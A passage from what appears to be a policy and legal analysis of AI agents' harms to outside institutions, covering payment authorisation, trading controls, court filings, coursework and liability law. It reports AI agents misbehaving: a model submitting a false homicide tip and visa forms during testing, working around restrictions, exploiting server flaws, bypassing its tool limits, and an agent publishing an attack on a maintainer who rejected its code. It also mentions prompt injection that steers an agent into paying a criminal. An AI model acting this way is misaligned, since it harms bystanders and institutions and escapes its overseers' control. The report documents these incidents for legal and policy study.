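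The duties in the draft are owed mostly to the user. An agent must not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm or depart from the user's reasonable expectations. It must keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request. Neither the platform nor a stranger whose reservation the agent cancels has a right to see these records, although the platform may complain to the FTC. The FTC could remove a provider from the register if its agent broke these duties. For other enforcement, the draft attributes to the provider "a pattern or practice" of violations, a phrase that does not easily cover a single purchase, however harmful.

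The draft counts even a user who operates an agent solely for himself as a provider, so someone like Bird would have to register before sending OpenClaw through the new interface. Registration might involve little more than a declaration, but it would at least link the agent's visit to a named person.

Davis Wright Tremaine finds that the bill also does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user to a transaction, or who pays when a properly identified agent does something the user never authorised. The firm's example is a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected.

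### When the customer pays for the agent's mistake

Suppose the user had told the agent to spend no more than $200 and it paid $900 from the user's bank account. In the United States, Regulation E governs most electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. If a thief had used the user's debit card, the user would lose at most $50 by reporting the theft within two business days of discovering it. But when the agent overspends, the user would probably bear the whole $900 unless the hotel refunded some of it.

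The reason is that a transfer counts as unauthorised only if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. The definition also excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of using the account, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. Under the official commentary, if a family member or co-worker given the device exceeds their authority, the consumer is fully liable until the bank receives that notice.

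The transfer is not unauthorised under Regulation E, even though an agent is not a family member and the regulation, like the CFAA, refers to persons. If the agent is only a tool, the customer made the transfer. If the company running the agent made it, the customer had given that company the password. The hotel room may also count as a benefit to the customer, which would be a separate reason to reject the claim.

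The rule made sense for the situation it was written for, in which a customer lends a card to someone such as a nephew. The bank cannot know what the customer told him, and the customer can choose someone more reliable. A customer who uses an agent still knows more than the bank about the instruction, but knows little about how the agent will interpret it. The case is harder when a criminal hides text on a web page that causes the agent to send the criminal money. Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if somebody obtained the access device by fraud, but here the agent already had the device and the criminal never obtained it.

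Banks have begun to add terms about agents to their contracts. JPMorgan's October 2026 terms make customers responsible for losses their agents cause. US law does not let consumers waive their rights under the statute behind Regulation E, so a bank cannot use its contract to make a theft count as an authorised payment. But if the law already treats the agent's payment as authorised, the customer has no statutory right to a refund.

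Credit cards come under different rules, which limit the customer's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and a shop that receives the correct card details from the customer's chosen agent has good grounds to assume the agent has authority.

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. If the payer denies consenting, the bank must prove that the payment was properly authenticated, and a record that the right credentials were used is not necessarily enough to prove consent. A customer whose agent paid €900 instead of €200 can therefore argue that they did not consent to the payment. The bank can answer that the customer agreed to treat use of the credentials as consent and then gave them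 to the agent. Even if the payment was unauthorised, a customer who was grossly negligent with the credentials may have to bear the full loss. Whether giving them to a well-known assistant is grossly negligent is unclear, and the answer may change as more people do it.

### Approving one payment

The same directive also regulates individual payments. For most online payments that a customer initiates, the bank must ask for two of three kinds of proof: something the customer knows, such as a password; has, such as a phone; or is, such as a fingerprint. For a remote payment, the proof must also be tied to one amount and one payee, a requirement called dynamic linking.

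Suppose a customer's agent finds a flight for €180. The bank shows the customer the amount and the airline's name, and the customer approves them with a fingerprint. The bank's system then generates a code that is valid only for €180 and that airline. The code fails if the agent, the airline or a criminal changes the amount to €240, or if the money would go to a reseller with a similar name. The bank does not have to know why anything changed or whether software was involved.

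The code contains no travel date, so an agent that books Tuesday instead of Thursday at the same price will pass the check. The check also assumes that the customer approves the payment, so it depends on keeping the agent separate from the means of approval. If the agent can read the bank's messages and control the phone, it may be able to supply both proofs, and the customer will first see the €180 on a statement.

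To spare customers a check on every small purchase, a bank may skip it for remote payments of up to €30. One way to limit this exemption is to require the check again once the earlier payments since the last check total more than €100. An agent making €25 purchases could then complete five in a row. Before the fifth, the earlier payments total exactly €100, which is still allowed. Before the sixth, they total €125, so the bank must carry out the check. This limits how much the agent can spend between checks, but nobody reviews any of the five purchases. Banks with low fraud rates may also exempt much larger payments that they judge to be low-risk.

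Some developers build limits into their agents. Muse generates a card for each transaction and asks for approval before spending money, according to PPC Land. This resembles the European rule, but Meta can change its own safeguard, while the directive requires the customer's bank to run the check whether or not the agent's developer built one in. Payment companies are also working on signed mandates, in which a customer states in advance what an agent may buy.

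### Checking and recording one order

Securities markets have handled automated orders for decades, and their rules are designed partly to catch mistaken ones. In the United States, the SEC's market access rule requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to check orders before they reach it and reject any that exceed set limits on price or size, appear to be duplicates, or would take a customer past a total credit limit. The broker must control these checks itself and normally cannot leave them to the customer whose software sends the orders. The EU has similar requirements for firms that trade by algorithm, including limits on the value and volume of orders and a function that cancels all outstanding orders at once.

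Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy $5,000 worth of a stock priced at $50 a share, which is 100 shares. The agent confuses dollars with shares and orders 5,000 shares, which would cost $250,000. The broker limits this customer to $10,000 per order and $20,000 in total, so it rejects the order. The agent then splits the order into 50 orders of 100 shares each.

| Order | Value | Total bought if accepted | Result |
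|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 shares | $250,000 | $250,000 | Rejected, above the limit per order |
| First 100 shares | $5,000 | $5,000 | Accepted |
| Second 100 shares | $5,000 | $10,000 | Accepted |
| Third 100 shares | $5,000 | $15,000 | Accepted |
| Fourth 100 shares | $5,000 | $20,000 | Accepted |
| Fifth 100 shares | $5,000 | $25,000 | Rejected, above the total limit |

The customer ends up with 400 shares instead of 100. If the price falls by 10%, the loss is $2,000, compared with $500 on the intended purchase and $25,000 on the original mistake. A check for duplicates might have stopped the agent sooner. The limits prevented most of the damage, even though the broker could not have learned from them that the customer wanted 100 shares.

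A limit on the total matters as much as a limit on each order. On 1 August 2012, faulty software in the trading firm Knight Capital's order router turned 212 small customer orders into millions of orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control to compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it, and the firm paid $12 million to settle the case. Many of the orders would have looked unremarkable alone, so checking each one separately could have missed the problem. A sale-by-sale check of Anthropic's office shop would have had the same weakness. Financial firms address it by adding up actions as they happen.

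Trading rules also require a record of who was behind an order. When an EU investment firm reports a transaction, it must identify the client and the person or algorithm within the firm responsible for carrying out the trade. If the firm made the investment decision itself, it must also identify the person or algorithm that made it. Each algorithm has its own identifying code, which the firm must use consistently. A regulator investigating a strange series of trades can sort them by algorithm and question the firm that reported them.

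These fields cover algorithms inside the firm. If a private investor's own assistant sends an order through a broker's app, the rule treats the decision as the client's. The report therefore identifies the investor, who must answer for the order, but not the assistant. If 3,000 investors sold the same share within a minute, the reports would not show that they were all using one company's agent. Adding a field for outside agents would be a modest change, although investors would have to tell their brokers which agents they were using.

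### What finance has that other sectors lack

All these rules place duties on companies. The bank must authenticate the payment and the broker must test the order, and each can be fined or lose its licence for failing to do so. In that sense, finance supports the view that companies are the right thing to regulate. But the duty is to examine each act, and it falls on the company that handles the act, whether or not that company built the agent or knows that one exists.

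This depends on licensed intermediaries. A payment passes through at least one bank or payment company, and most investors can reach an exchange only through a broker. There is no licensed intermediary between OpenClaw and a gym. The booking software's supplier comes closest, but it needs no licence, and no regulator would examine how it checks cancellations.

Finance also uses standard messages. Every payment has an amount, a currency and a payee, so one rule can work for millions of merchants, and a limit can be a single number. Requests to cancel a reservation may differ between suppliers and may have no field for the person who approved them. There is also no obvious way to put a number on how serious it is to delete a graduate's profile from a university's careers portal.

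The third advantage is that several parties keep matching records of the same event. The payer's bank and the payee's bank can both look up a disputed transfer by its reference and compare their records. The recruitment agency and the university in the Lyon example had no shared reference.

Shopping and payment agents concern other regulators as well as financial ones. On 30 October 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and communications regulator Ofcom issued a joint statement on AI agents. One purchase can easily concern more than one of them. If a website misleads an agent into buying an overpriced ticket, the CMA may be interested in the website, the FCA in the payment and the ICO in what the agent did with the traveller's passport details. A customer who complains about that ticket should not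 have to work out which of the three events caused the loss before finding the right regulator.

Other sectors could not copy all of this cheaply. Licensing every company that takes bookings would cost far more than harms such as a lost place in a pilates class would justify. Standard messages would be easier. Suppliers of booking, records and admissions software could agree on one field for the person affected by a change and another for the person who approved it. But banks adopted their checks because the law and their own losses gave them little choice. A software supplier whose customers bear the losses has much less reason to reject a request because one of those fields is empty.

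## Agents that file reports, coursework, court papers and code

Police tip lines, courts and open-source projects accept submissions, often from strangers, so an agent can use these channels without a stolen password or unauthorized access. The harm comes from the submissions, which may be false, unwanted or too numerous for staff to read. The institution has to do the work of checking them even if it rejects them all.

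### A false murder tip

The Philadelphia Police Department runs PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where anyone can send in information about an open homicide case. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in the site's form, leaving the fields for a name and contact details blank. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes two lines of the tip, "I may have information regarding this case" and "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area."

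Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On a page with a tip form, an obvious example task is to submit a tip, so the model more or less followed its instructions. Anthropic attributes most of the incidents it disclosed in October to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. The tip looks more like the result of a badly designed exercise, because somebody let the model practise on live pages.

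The practical harm was slight because the site's records listed the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it to the police. But the department learned of the tip only 81 days after the model sent it, when Anthropic got in touch on 7 October, a date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). According to a White House statement that Prokerala reproduces, Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, so the tip went unnoticed for about ten weeks and Anthropic told the police a week or two later. In a statement that Fortune quotes, the department said that technology companies must take all necessary steps to keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

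A tip line could not easily prevent this by asking for names, because some witnesses fear the killer and will only write anonymously. For the same reason, the blank fields in this tip were not a sign that anything was wrong. The police must judge a tip by its content, and a vague claim to have seen someone reads the same whether a frightened neighbour or a language model wrote it. This tip had too little detail to mislead anyone, but one with a plausible street name might have taken up several days of a detective's time.

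### Visa applications

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the company contacted the police, sorts the incidents into four categories. In one, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In the others, it used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got past a token or fee to reach data, or used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web tool. The company judged the cases to have had "minimal real-world impact". It notified each government agency involved but did not name the organisations, partly at their request.

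One agency, the State Department, has since identified itself. A spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's AI Model Triggers White House Crackdown After Filing 20 Visas* (2026) puts the number at 20. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that one was submitted in May and 19 in August, and that the department had not processed any when reviewers found them.

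Unlike a tip line, a visa system makes a named person responsible for each submission. On the usual US form for temporary visas, the DS-160, applicants must sign electronically themselves, even if somebody else filled in the answers, and must certify that the answers are true. If the model used that form, it must have completed the signature page too. The signature consists of some typed details and a click, and an agent can supply both. The certification is still useful against a person who lies, because that person can lose the visa or face prosecution, but it does nothing to stop a model that is practising on forms.

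The incident prompted the first action by the White House's new Super Intelligence Task Force, which told AI companies to report and immediately fix rogue behaviour by their products. Gold calls this a rare effort by the Trump administration to exert more power over the developers. Anthropic has also cut back its models' internet access during testing, which should reduce stray forms from its own laboratory but will not affect agents that customers run.

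### A rejected change to matplotlib

Volunteers maintain Matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. One of them, Scott Shambaugh, described his dispute with an agent in a blog post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, which jmason (2026) quotes at length. Shambaugh wrote that coding agents had brought a surge of poor contributions, and that the project now required a human who could show that they understood any new code. Until a few weeks earlier, the trouble had come only from people pasting in AI output.

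In February 2026 an account named crabby-rathbun submitted a pull request, a proposal to merge a change into a project's code. Willison (2026), who wrote about Shambaugh's post the same week, describes the change as a minor potential speed improvement, offered in response to a task labelled "Good first issue". Projects usually reserve such tasks for newcomers to learn from, and this one was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. Shambaugh closed the request.

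The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* recounts how the agent then researched his background and published a post attacking his character. The agent replied to the closure with a link to the post. Willison judged from the account's profile that the agent was running on OpenClaw, which also connected the model to the gym's booking system in the fitness-class case.

Of these two acts, the project could deal only with the pull request. The code may have been good, but the pull request was unwanted because of who had sent it, and closing it took a volunteer a few minutes. The blog post did not go through any channel that matplotlib controlled, so the project could not close it, and it harmed Shambaugh personally.

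Shambaugh later reported that someone claiming to be the agent's operator had written to him anonymously, calling the agent a social experiment and denying having told it to attack him. GitHub, the website that hosts matplotlib's code, allows automated accounts if a human sets them up and takes responsibility for what they do. But it asks that human for little more than a working email address, so Shambaugh could not find out who was responsible unless that person came forward.

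The technology site Ars Technica covered the same dispute in an article containing quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. A person had published the AI-written text under a byline, and the editor retracted the article and apologised within days. The false quotations were at least as bad as anything in the pull request, but readers knew whom to hold responsible for them.

### The cost of checking

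PC Gamer distinguishes between AI output that people copy into a project and requests that agents submit by themselves. The distinction matters for deciding who is responsible, but it makes little difference to maintainers' workload, since someone has to read both.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, said in July 2025 that each report of a security flaw occupied three or four people for half an hour, and sometimes for as long as three hours. About a fifth of that year's reports looked like AI-generated junk, and only about one in twenty had described a real weakness. If three people spend half an hour each on a worthless report, it takes up an hour and a half of skilled work, and 20 such reports take up 30 hours. Sending them may take almost no time. Curl stopped paying rewards for security reports at the end of January 2026. This removes the incentive for people who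 submit junk hoping for money, but it may not affect an agent whose owner has simply told it to look for bugs.

A ban on AI would also exclude useful reports. In autumn 2025 curl fixed dozens of real faults that a researcher had found with AI tools and reported, and Stenberg praised that work. Those reports differed from the junk because somebody competent had examined them first. The Linux kernel's developers have based their rule on this kind of human review. Contributors have long had to add a line to each change certifying that they have the right to submit it. The kernel's guidance on AI tools forbids an agent to add that line and makes the human who adds it responsible for reviewing the code.

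This is a good rule for honest contributors because it tells them what they are promising. Its weakness is that an agent can type the certification, a line of text with a name and an email address, as easily as it types the code. The kernel's maintainers know many of their contributors, and a stranger usually has to earn their trust over time. Matplotlib's tasks for newcomers are meant for people who have not yet had a chance to earn that trust.

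Licensed professions can go further. Actuarial Review is a magazine that volunteer actuaries write for other actuaries. Its article *The STEM hero at the front lines of the AI revolution* discusses hypothetical agents that write for the magazine or complete professional exams. The article predicts that the profession would promptly identify and discipline the agents' creators, but adds, "wouldn't they?" The doubt is reasonable, because the profession can revoke the credential of an actuary who passes off an agent's exam as her own, but not punish a stranger without a credential in the same way for having an agent submit articles.

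### Coursework

Students who enrol at a university or with an online course provider log in to a personal account and agree to rules on academic honesty. The institution treats whatever comes from that account as the student's work.

In October 2025 a developer posted a short video of Comet, Perplexity's browser, working through an assignment he had told it to complete on the online course platform Coursera. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, replied publicly, "Absolutely don't do this." The video is good evidence that an agent could do the work, but it does not show how many students were using one. Documented harm from agents in education is still scarce compared with the very large number of complaints about chatbot essays.

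Using an agent for coursework differs from using a chatbot in who submits the work, which is the act at issue, though the two are easy to confuse. A student who asks a chatbot for an essay and uploads it has read the question, or at least copied it, and has chosen to hand in the answer. An agent opens the quiz, selects the answers and submits them itself, and the student may never learn what the course covered. If the course includes a discussion forum, the agent may also reply to classmates, who then spend time responding to software.

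Comet runs in the student's own browser, so the course platform, like Amazon, has difficulty distinguishing it from an ordinary user. Instructure, which makes the widely used learning platform Canvas, acknowledged in 2025 that it could not completely block agents, particularly those running on students' own devices. An agent's provider can do more, because it can train the agent to refuse graded work. That would help, although an agent cannot always tell a graded quiz from a practice one.

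Once a teacher can prove that an agent did the work, responsibility is rarely in doubt, since the student wanted the assignment done and the account is in the student's name. Proof is hard to get because enrolment identifies who will receive the mark but not who did the work. Institutions therefore usually watch the student do some of it, in a supervised exam or a conversation about the essay. Both are expensive, and the institution pays for them whether or not a particular student has cheated.

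### Signatures in court

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every paper submitted to the court, or the party to sign it if they have no lawyer. Whoever presents the paper certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis, that its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will, and that its purpose is not to harass anyone or cause delay. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the signer cannot delegate this duty.

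*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) illustrates the rule. A lawyer for a passenger suing an airline used ChatGPT for research, and it invented several court decisions. That lawyer was not admitted to practise in the federal court hearing the case, so a colleague signed the paper. The colleague had not read any of the decisions it cited. Neither the airline's lawyers nor the judge could find those decisions. When the court demanded copies, the passenger's lawyers filed extracts that ChatGPT had also invented.

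Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also made them write to the real judges whose names appeared on the invented decisions. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool for assistance. The lawyer who signed the paper had not used ChatGPT, but he was still responsible because he had certified something he had not checked. The court did not need to decide whether OpenAI had tested its model properly or to understand how the model worked.

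This strongly supports the view that existing law can deal with AI, though it concerns AI-written text that people filed. Well-documented cases of an agent filing a court paper by itself are hard to find, but the rules make it fairly clear what would happen. In federal civil cases, a filing counts as signed by a person if it comes through their electronic filing account, they authorised it, and their name is in the signature block.

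Suppose a lawyer tells an agent to deal with a response due on Friday, and the agent drafts the response and files it through her account overnight. If her instruction authorised the filing, the paper carries her signature, and she has certified a document she never read. If it did not, the paper is unsigned, and the court must strike it out unless she promptly corrects the omission. Either way, the paper can stay in the case only if a person takes responsibility for it. The gym's booking software had no comparable requirement, so the cancellation took effect without any person's approval.

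But the court cannot tell from the filing which of the two happened, or that nobody read it. It will probably find out as the court in *Mata* did, after the other side has paid its lawyers to look for decisions that do not exist.

Sanctions have also failed to stop AI errors in court papers. The researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about such errors, including invented citations, held more than 500 by the end of 2025. In July of that year, a federal judge in Alabama disqualified three lawyers from a case over invented citations, observing that if fines and embarrassment were effective deterrents, there would not be so many such cases to cite. Some of the growth in cases must come from more lawyers using AI, so the rate of error per filing may be falling, but judges still have to read the papers that contain errors.

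People without lawyers are harder to deter, since they have no licence to lose and may not know the citations need checking. In 2024 a Missouri appeals court ordered a self-represented man to pay $10,000 towards his opponent's costs after nearly all the decisions cited in his brief turned out to be fictitious. He said he had hired an online consultant to prepare it. An agent would let such a person file ten motions for less than a lawyer would charge to advise on one, and each motion would carry the person's own signature.

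### Public consultations

Government agencies that ask for public comments usually want to hear from people who would never sign anything under threat of a fine. The US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments in 2017 on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general investigated for several years and concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student used automated software to submit more than 7.7 million under invented names and addresses. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced another 8.5 million, many in the names of real people who had not agreed.

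The case is evidence about the comment channel rather than about agents, since no AI agent was involved. Every comment carried a name, but the commission did not verify the names, so they did not show who had written the comments. Many of the false comments used the same few phrases in different orders, which made them easier to spot than an agent's would be. An agent can write each comment from scratch and describe a different family in each.

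The number of comments may matter less than it seems, because American agencies must respond to significant points however many people make them. An agency could group a million similar comments and answer them once. A single detailed comment with invented test results might well take its staff longer to assess. Verifying the commenter's name would help only if staff could ask that person for the data. Requiring every commenter to prove their identity would deter some false comments, but also some real people, such as an employee who wants to criticise an employer's safety record.

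### Clinics, pharmacies and insurers

Health care has little documented harm from agents acting on outside institutions, although agents already do work that could cause it. Some clinics and drug companies use voice agents to phone insurers and check what a patient's policy covers. Patients also use AI to write appeals when an insurer refuses to pay, but the patient usually reads and sends the letter.

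The most likely harm from a clinic's agent is a false statement on a form. Many insurers will pay for an expensive drug only if the patient has already tried a cheaper one. If the agent reports that the patient tried the cheaper drug for six weeks when the medical record shows three, the insurer may approve a drug it should have questioned, or may later refuse to pay for treatment the patient has already had. The act at issue is submitting the request, even if a doctor had correctly decided that the patient needed the drug.

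Existing rules hold the clinic responsible for many such statements. Those who bill Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, certify that their claims are accurate. The False Claims Act penalises anyone who knowingly submits false claims, and it counts reckless disregard of the truth as knowledge. A clinic that lets an agent submit claims nobody reads would so have trouble defending itself by saying it didn't know they were false.

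A patient's own AI assistant is a harder case. It might book appointments at four clinics to keep the earliest, then fail to cancel the other three. Each booking would be valid and in the name of a real patient who could have kept the appointment. Other people who wanted the three unused slots would lose out. A clinic can charge for missed appointments, but no clinic has a reason to ask whether the patient has made the same booking elsewhere.

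The signature on an electronic prescription for a controlled drug, such as a strong opioid, comes closest to one that an agent cannot supply. In the United States, federal rules require the doctor to prove their identity in two separate ways when signing. The doctor must not share the password and must keep sole possession of any physical token. A human or AI assistant can prepare the prescription, but the doctor has to sign it.

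This takes a doctor a few seconds, which is reasonable for an opioid prescription but would be absurd for a comment on net neutrality. It shows that the doctor was there, but not that the doctor read what the agent had prepared. A doctor with 40 prescriptions waiting at the end of a shift may approve them as quickly as the system allows, and the pharmacy will still receive a valid signature for each one.

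## Who compensates the institution that was harmed

An institution normally absorbs the staff time spent reading a false tip or an unwanted pull request, but it may want somebody else to pay for a larger loss. In the Lyon example, the university's careers portal lost 40 graduates' profiles after a recruitment agency's agent logged in with a password it had found online. Suppose the university pays investigators $15,000, pays staff $9,000 in overtime to rebuild the profiles, and refunds $6,000 to employers who could not use the portal in the meantime. It is $30,000 worse off, and it has no contract with the recruitment agency, the company that built the system or the company that supplied the model.

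This section assumes that the university already knows whose agent it was, though finding that out may be harder than anything that follows. It also assumes for now that everyone involved is in California, which has a new statute on lawsuits over AI and is where OpenAI faces two suits over the Hugging Face break-in.

### Negligence

The university must prove that a defendant owed it a duty of care, that the defendant was careless, that the carelessness caused the loss, and that the law compensates losses of that kind. It matters little that the parties are strangers, because California law begins with a general duty to take ordinary care, which drivers owe even to pedestrians they have never met.

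The defendants would reply that they could not have foreseen that software for screening applicants would enter a university's portal and delete things. Yao (2026) takes this difficulty seriously in *Acting with AI*, because neither the developer nor the user can predict which steps an agent will choose. Some scholars answer that courts need only ask whether a failure of that general type was foreseeable. Yao accepts that this test can establish a duty of care but thinks it does little to divide the fault among several parties. The scholars' argument has become stronger since Aikido reproduced the gym agent's behaviour, because a company that releases a similar agent in 2028 will have trouble claiming that such conduct was unforeseeable.

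American courts sometimes decide whether a defendant was careless by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) discusses this comparison, known as the Learned Hand test. Suppose that making the agent ask before it deletes anything would cost the system provider $50,000 a year. Leaving out this precaution would be careless if it would prevent five losses a year like the university's, worth $150,000 in total, but reasonable if it would prevent only one every two years, worth $15,000 a year. The university knows of only one deletion, so it would need the provider's records to make the comparison.

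Proving causation is harder still, because even a well-designed agent might have deleted the profiles. Herbosch suggests borrowing the "loss of chance" approach from medical malpractice, under which a court multiplies the total harm by the probability that the defendant's fault caused it. If better training would have prevented the deletion in 40% of cases, the university would recover $12,000. But a California appeals court refused in 1991 to apply this approach even to doctors, so the university would probably have to show that careful development would more likely than not have saved the profiles, and at 40% it would recover nothing.

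American negligence law seldom compensates financial loss unless a person or property has also been harmed. This is the obstacle most likely to defeat this claim, and Herbosch's essay does not discuss it. In 2015 a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, and local businesses lost their customers. California's Supreme Court held in 2019 that the businesses could not recover their lost income in negligence, largely because it saw no workable way to decide how far such liability should extend. Courts make an exception for a special relationship, as when a building contractor's delays keep a restaurant closed, but the exception normally requires a transaction meant to affect the claimant. The recruitment agency's purchase of a screening tool was not meant to affect the university.

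The university could argue that the deleted profiles were its property, but it is unsettled whether data counts as property for this purpose. In a 2003 insurance case, a California appeals court held that losing a database was not a physical loss. The refunds to employers would be hard to recover either way.

The university would have a better chance of compensation in Lyon. The French Civil Code requires anyone whose fault causes damage to compensate for it, and French courts have no general rule against compensating financial loss that is certain and direct. German law is closer to California's. The university could therefore recover $30,000 for a deletion in one country and nothing for the same deletion in another, even before anyone has examined the agent.

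### When the agent exceeds its instructions

The university might prefer a claim that does not depend on anyone's carelessness. An employer must pay for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. If the agent were the recruitment agency's employee, the agency would probably have to pay.

American agency law does not treat software as an employee or any other kind of legal agent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the leading summary of that law, describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. An employer's liability also depends on the employee having committed a wrong, and a program cannot commit one because it owes no legal duties. The university would therefore have to show that a person or company was careless, which is again a negligence claim.

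Kolt uses agency law mainly to explain what can go wrong when somebody delegates work to an agent that knows more than they do and has wide discretion. He doubts that the usual remedies, such as incentives, monitoring and punishment, will work well on software that acts very quickly and whose decisions are hard to interpret. Desai and Riedl, in *Responsible AI Agents* (2025), are more confident that developers can control agents. They argue that the law should not make agents legal persons and that humans remain responsible for what agents do. This position makes sense for the university, because an agent with legal personality but no money could not compensate it. However, the position does not settle which human or company has to pay.

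Yao proposes settling that by examining the record of what the user asked for and what the agent did. If the user controls each step, the agent is a tool, and the ordinary law on defective products applies. If the user sets a goal and the agent works out the means, courts can borrow from the law on independent contractors, which depends on who controlled the work. If the agent changes its own goals or takes unapproved steps without checking with the user, Yao calls this "autonomous drift" and compares it to an employee's frolic, a departure from the job that the employer is not liable for. Strict product liability would then apply to the company behind the agent. One incident can pass through several of these stages. Yao's example is the agent that attacked the matplotlib volunteer. Its operator had allowed it to write a blog but apparently had not told it to attack anyone.

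The recruitment agent also seems to have drifted, since the agency asked it to screen applicants and it logged in to somebody else's portal. But in employment law, a frolic usually means that the employee was pursuing their own purpose, and the agent was trying to tidy a list of candidates for the agency. A clerk who made the same mistake would probably still have been acting in the course of employment, so the employer would be liable. Treating the deletion as drift could therefore excuse the agency and leave the university with a product claim, which has its own problems. Yao's approach also relies on the log of the interaction, which the agency or its supplier holds.

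Agency law is more useful to an institution that has made a deal with the agent. Yao retells a March 2026 report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. The organisers could point to a promise made in his name and argue that he had allowed the agent to appear authorised. The university has no such promise to enforce, because nobody asked for its agreement.

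### What California's AB 316 changes

Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, passed as AB 316, has removed one possible defence since 1 January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used the AI cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The rule covers all three companies in the university's case and would also cover a private user such as Bird.

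The statute does not create a new right to compensation. The university must still prove duty, carelessness, cause and a recoverable loss. The defendants may still dispute the cause, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, and blame one another or the university. If a jury found the university 20% at fault for letting an exposed password keep working, its $30,000 recovery would fall to $24,000. Under California law, it could then collect the whole $24,000 from any defendant found liable for the loss, and that defendant could seek contributions from the others. This helps considerably when three companies each contributed to the harm, but the university must first prove its case against at least one of them.

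How much AB 316 adds is debatable. An agent is not a legal person, so courts already had little reason to treat it as a separate wrongdoer. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and made the airline compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about fares. The statute may mainly stop a company from arguing that its agent's unexpected choice broke the causal chain between the company's conduct and the harm. The company can still make the similar argument that it could not have foreseen the choice.

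### Product liability in California and the EU

If the university sued the system provider over a defective product, strict liability might not help it much. Herbosch explains that American law imposes liability without fault mainly for manufacturing defects, where something went wrong in making the product. Most harmful AI outputs come from training, which courts would usually treat as part of the design. A design claim depends on whether the company could reasonably have made the product safer, which is close to a negligence test. Producers must also warn users of dangers. A warning that the tool may enter other organisations' systems might make the recruitment agency more careful, and more clearly liable if it was not, but the university would not receive it. American product liability also generally excludes purely financial loss.

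The European Union has gone further with its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, which expressly counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was careless. When judging whether a product is as safe as people are entitled to expect, courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after release.

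The directive also covers software that changes after sale. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a connected service still within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. An agent whose provider replaces the underlying model every few months fits this rule well. The maker of a defective component, which could include the model provider, can also be liable.

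Courts can also help claimants prove their case. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. When technical complexity makes a defect or its effects excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume either one if the claimant has shown that it is likely.

The university could not use these rules, because Article 5 gives the right to compensation to natural persons and an organisation cannot claim for its own losses. Article 6 covers death, injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data, but it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. According to the directive's recitals, purely financial loss does not by itself give rise to liability. Even if the university could claim, these limits would leave little basis for recovering the investigators'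 fees, the overtime and the refunds.

If the same agent had deleted somebody's family photographs, the owner could sue the manufacturer without proving fault. The 40 graduates have a less certain claim. They are natural persons, but a profile for finding work may count as professional data, and under the directive's recitals, a person who can recover data free of charge has not necessarily lost anything. The stranger in the fitness-class case would have no claim for losing a place in a queue. OpenClaw raises a further problem because the directive does not apply to free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

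The directive has these limits because it protects consumers, and lawmakers could assume that organisations would look after themselves through contracts and insurance. But an organisation cannot negotiate with the supplier of an agent it did not know existed, as it can with a supplier whose software it has chosen.

The directive still leaves the university free to sue for fault under French law. French law also holds the person in charge of a thing responsible for damage it causes, even without proof of fault. The university could argue that the recruitment agency was in charge of the agent, but it is unclear whether software counts as a "thing", or whether a customer is in charge of a model that runs on another company's servers.

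### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

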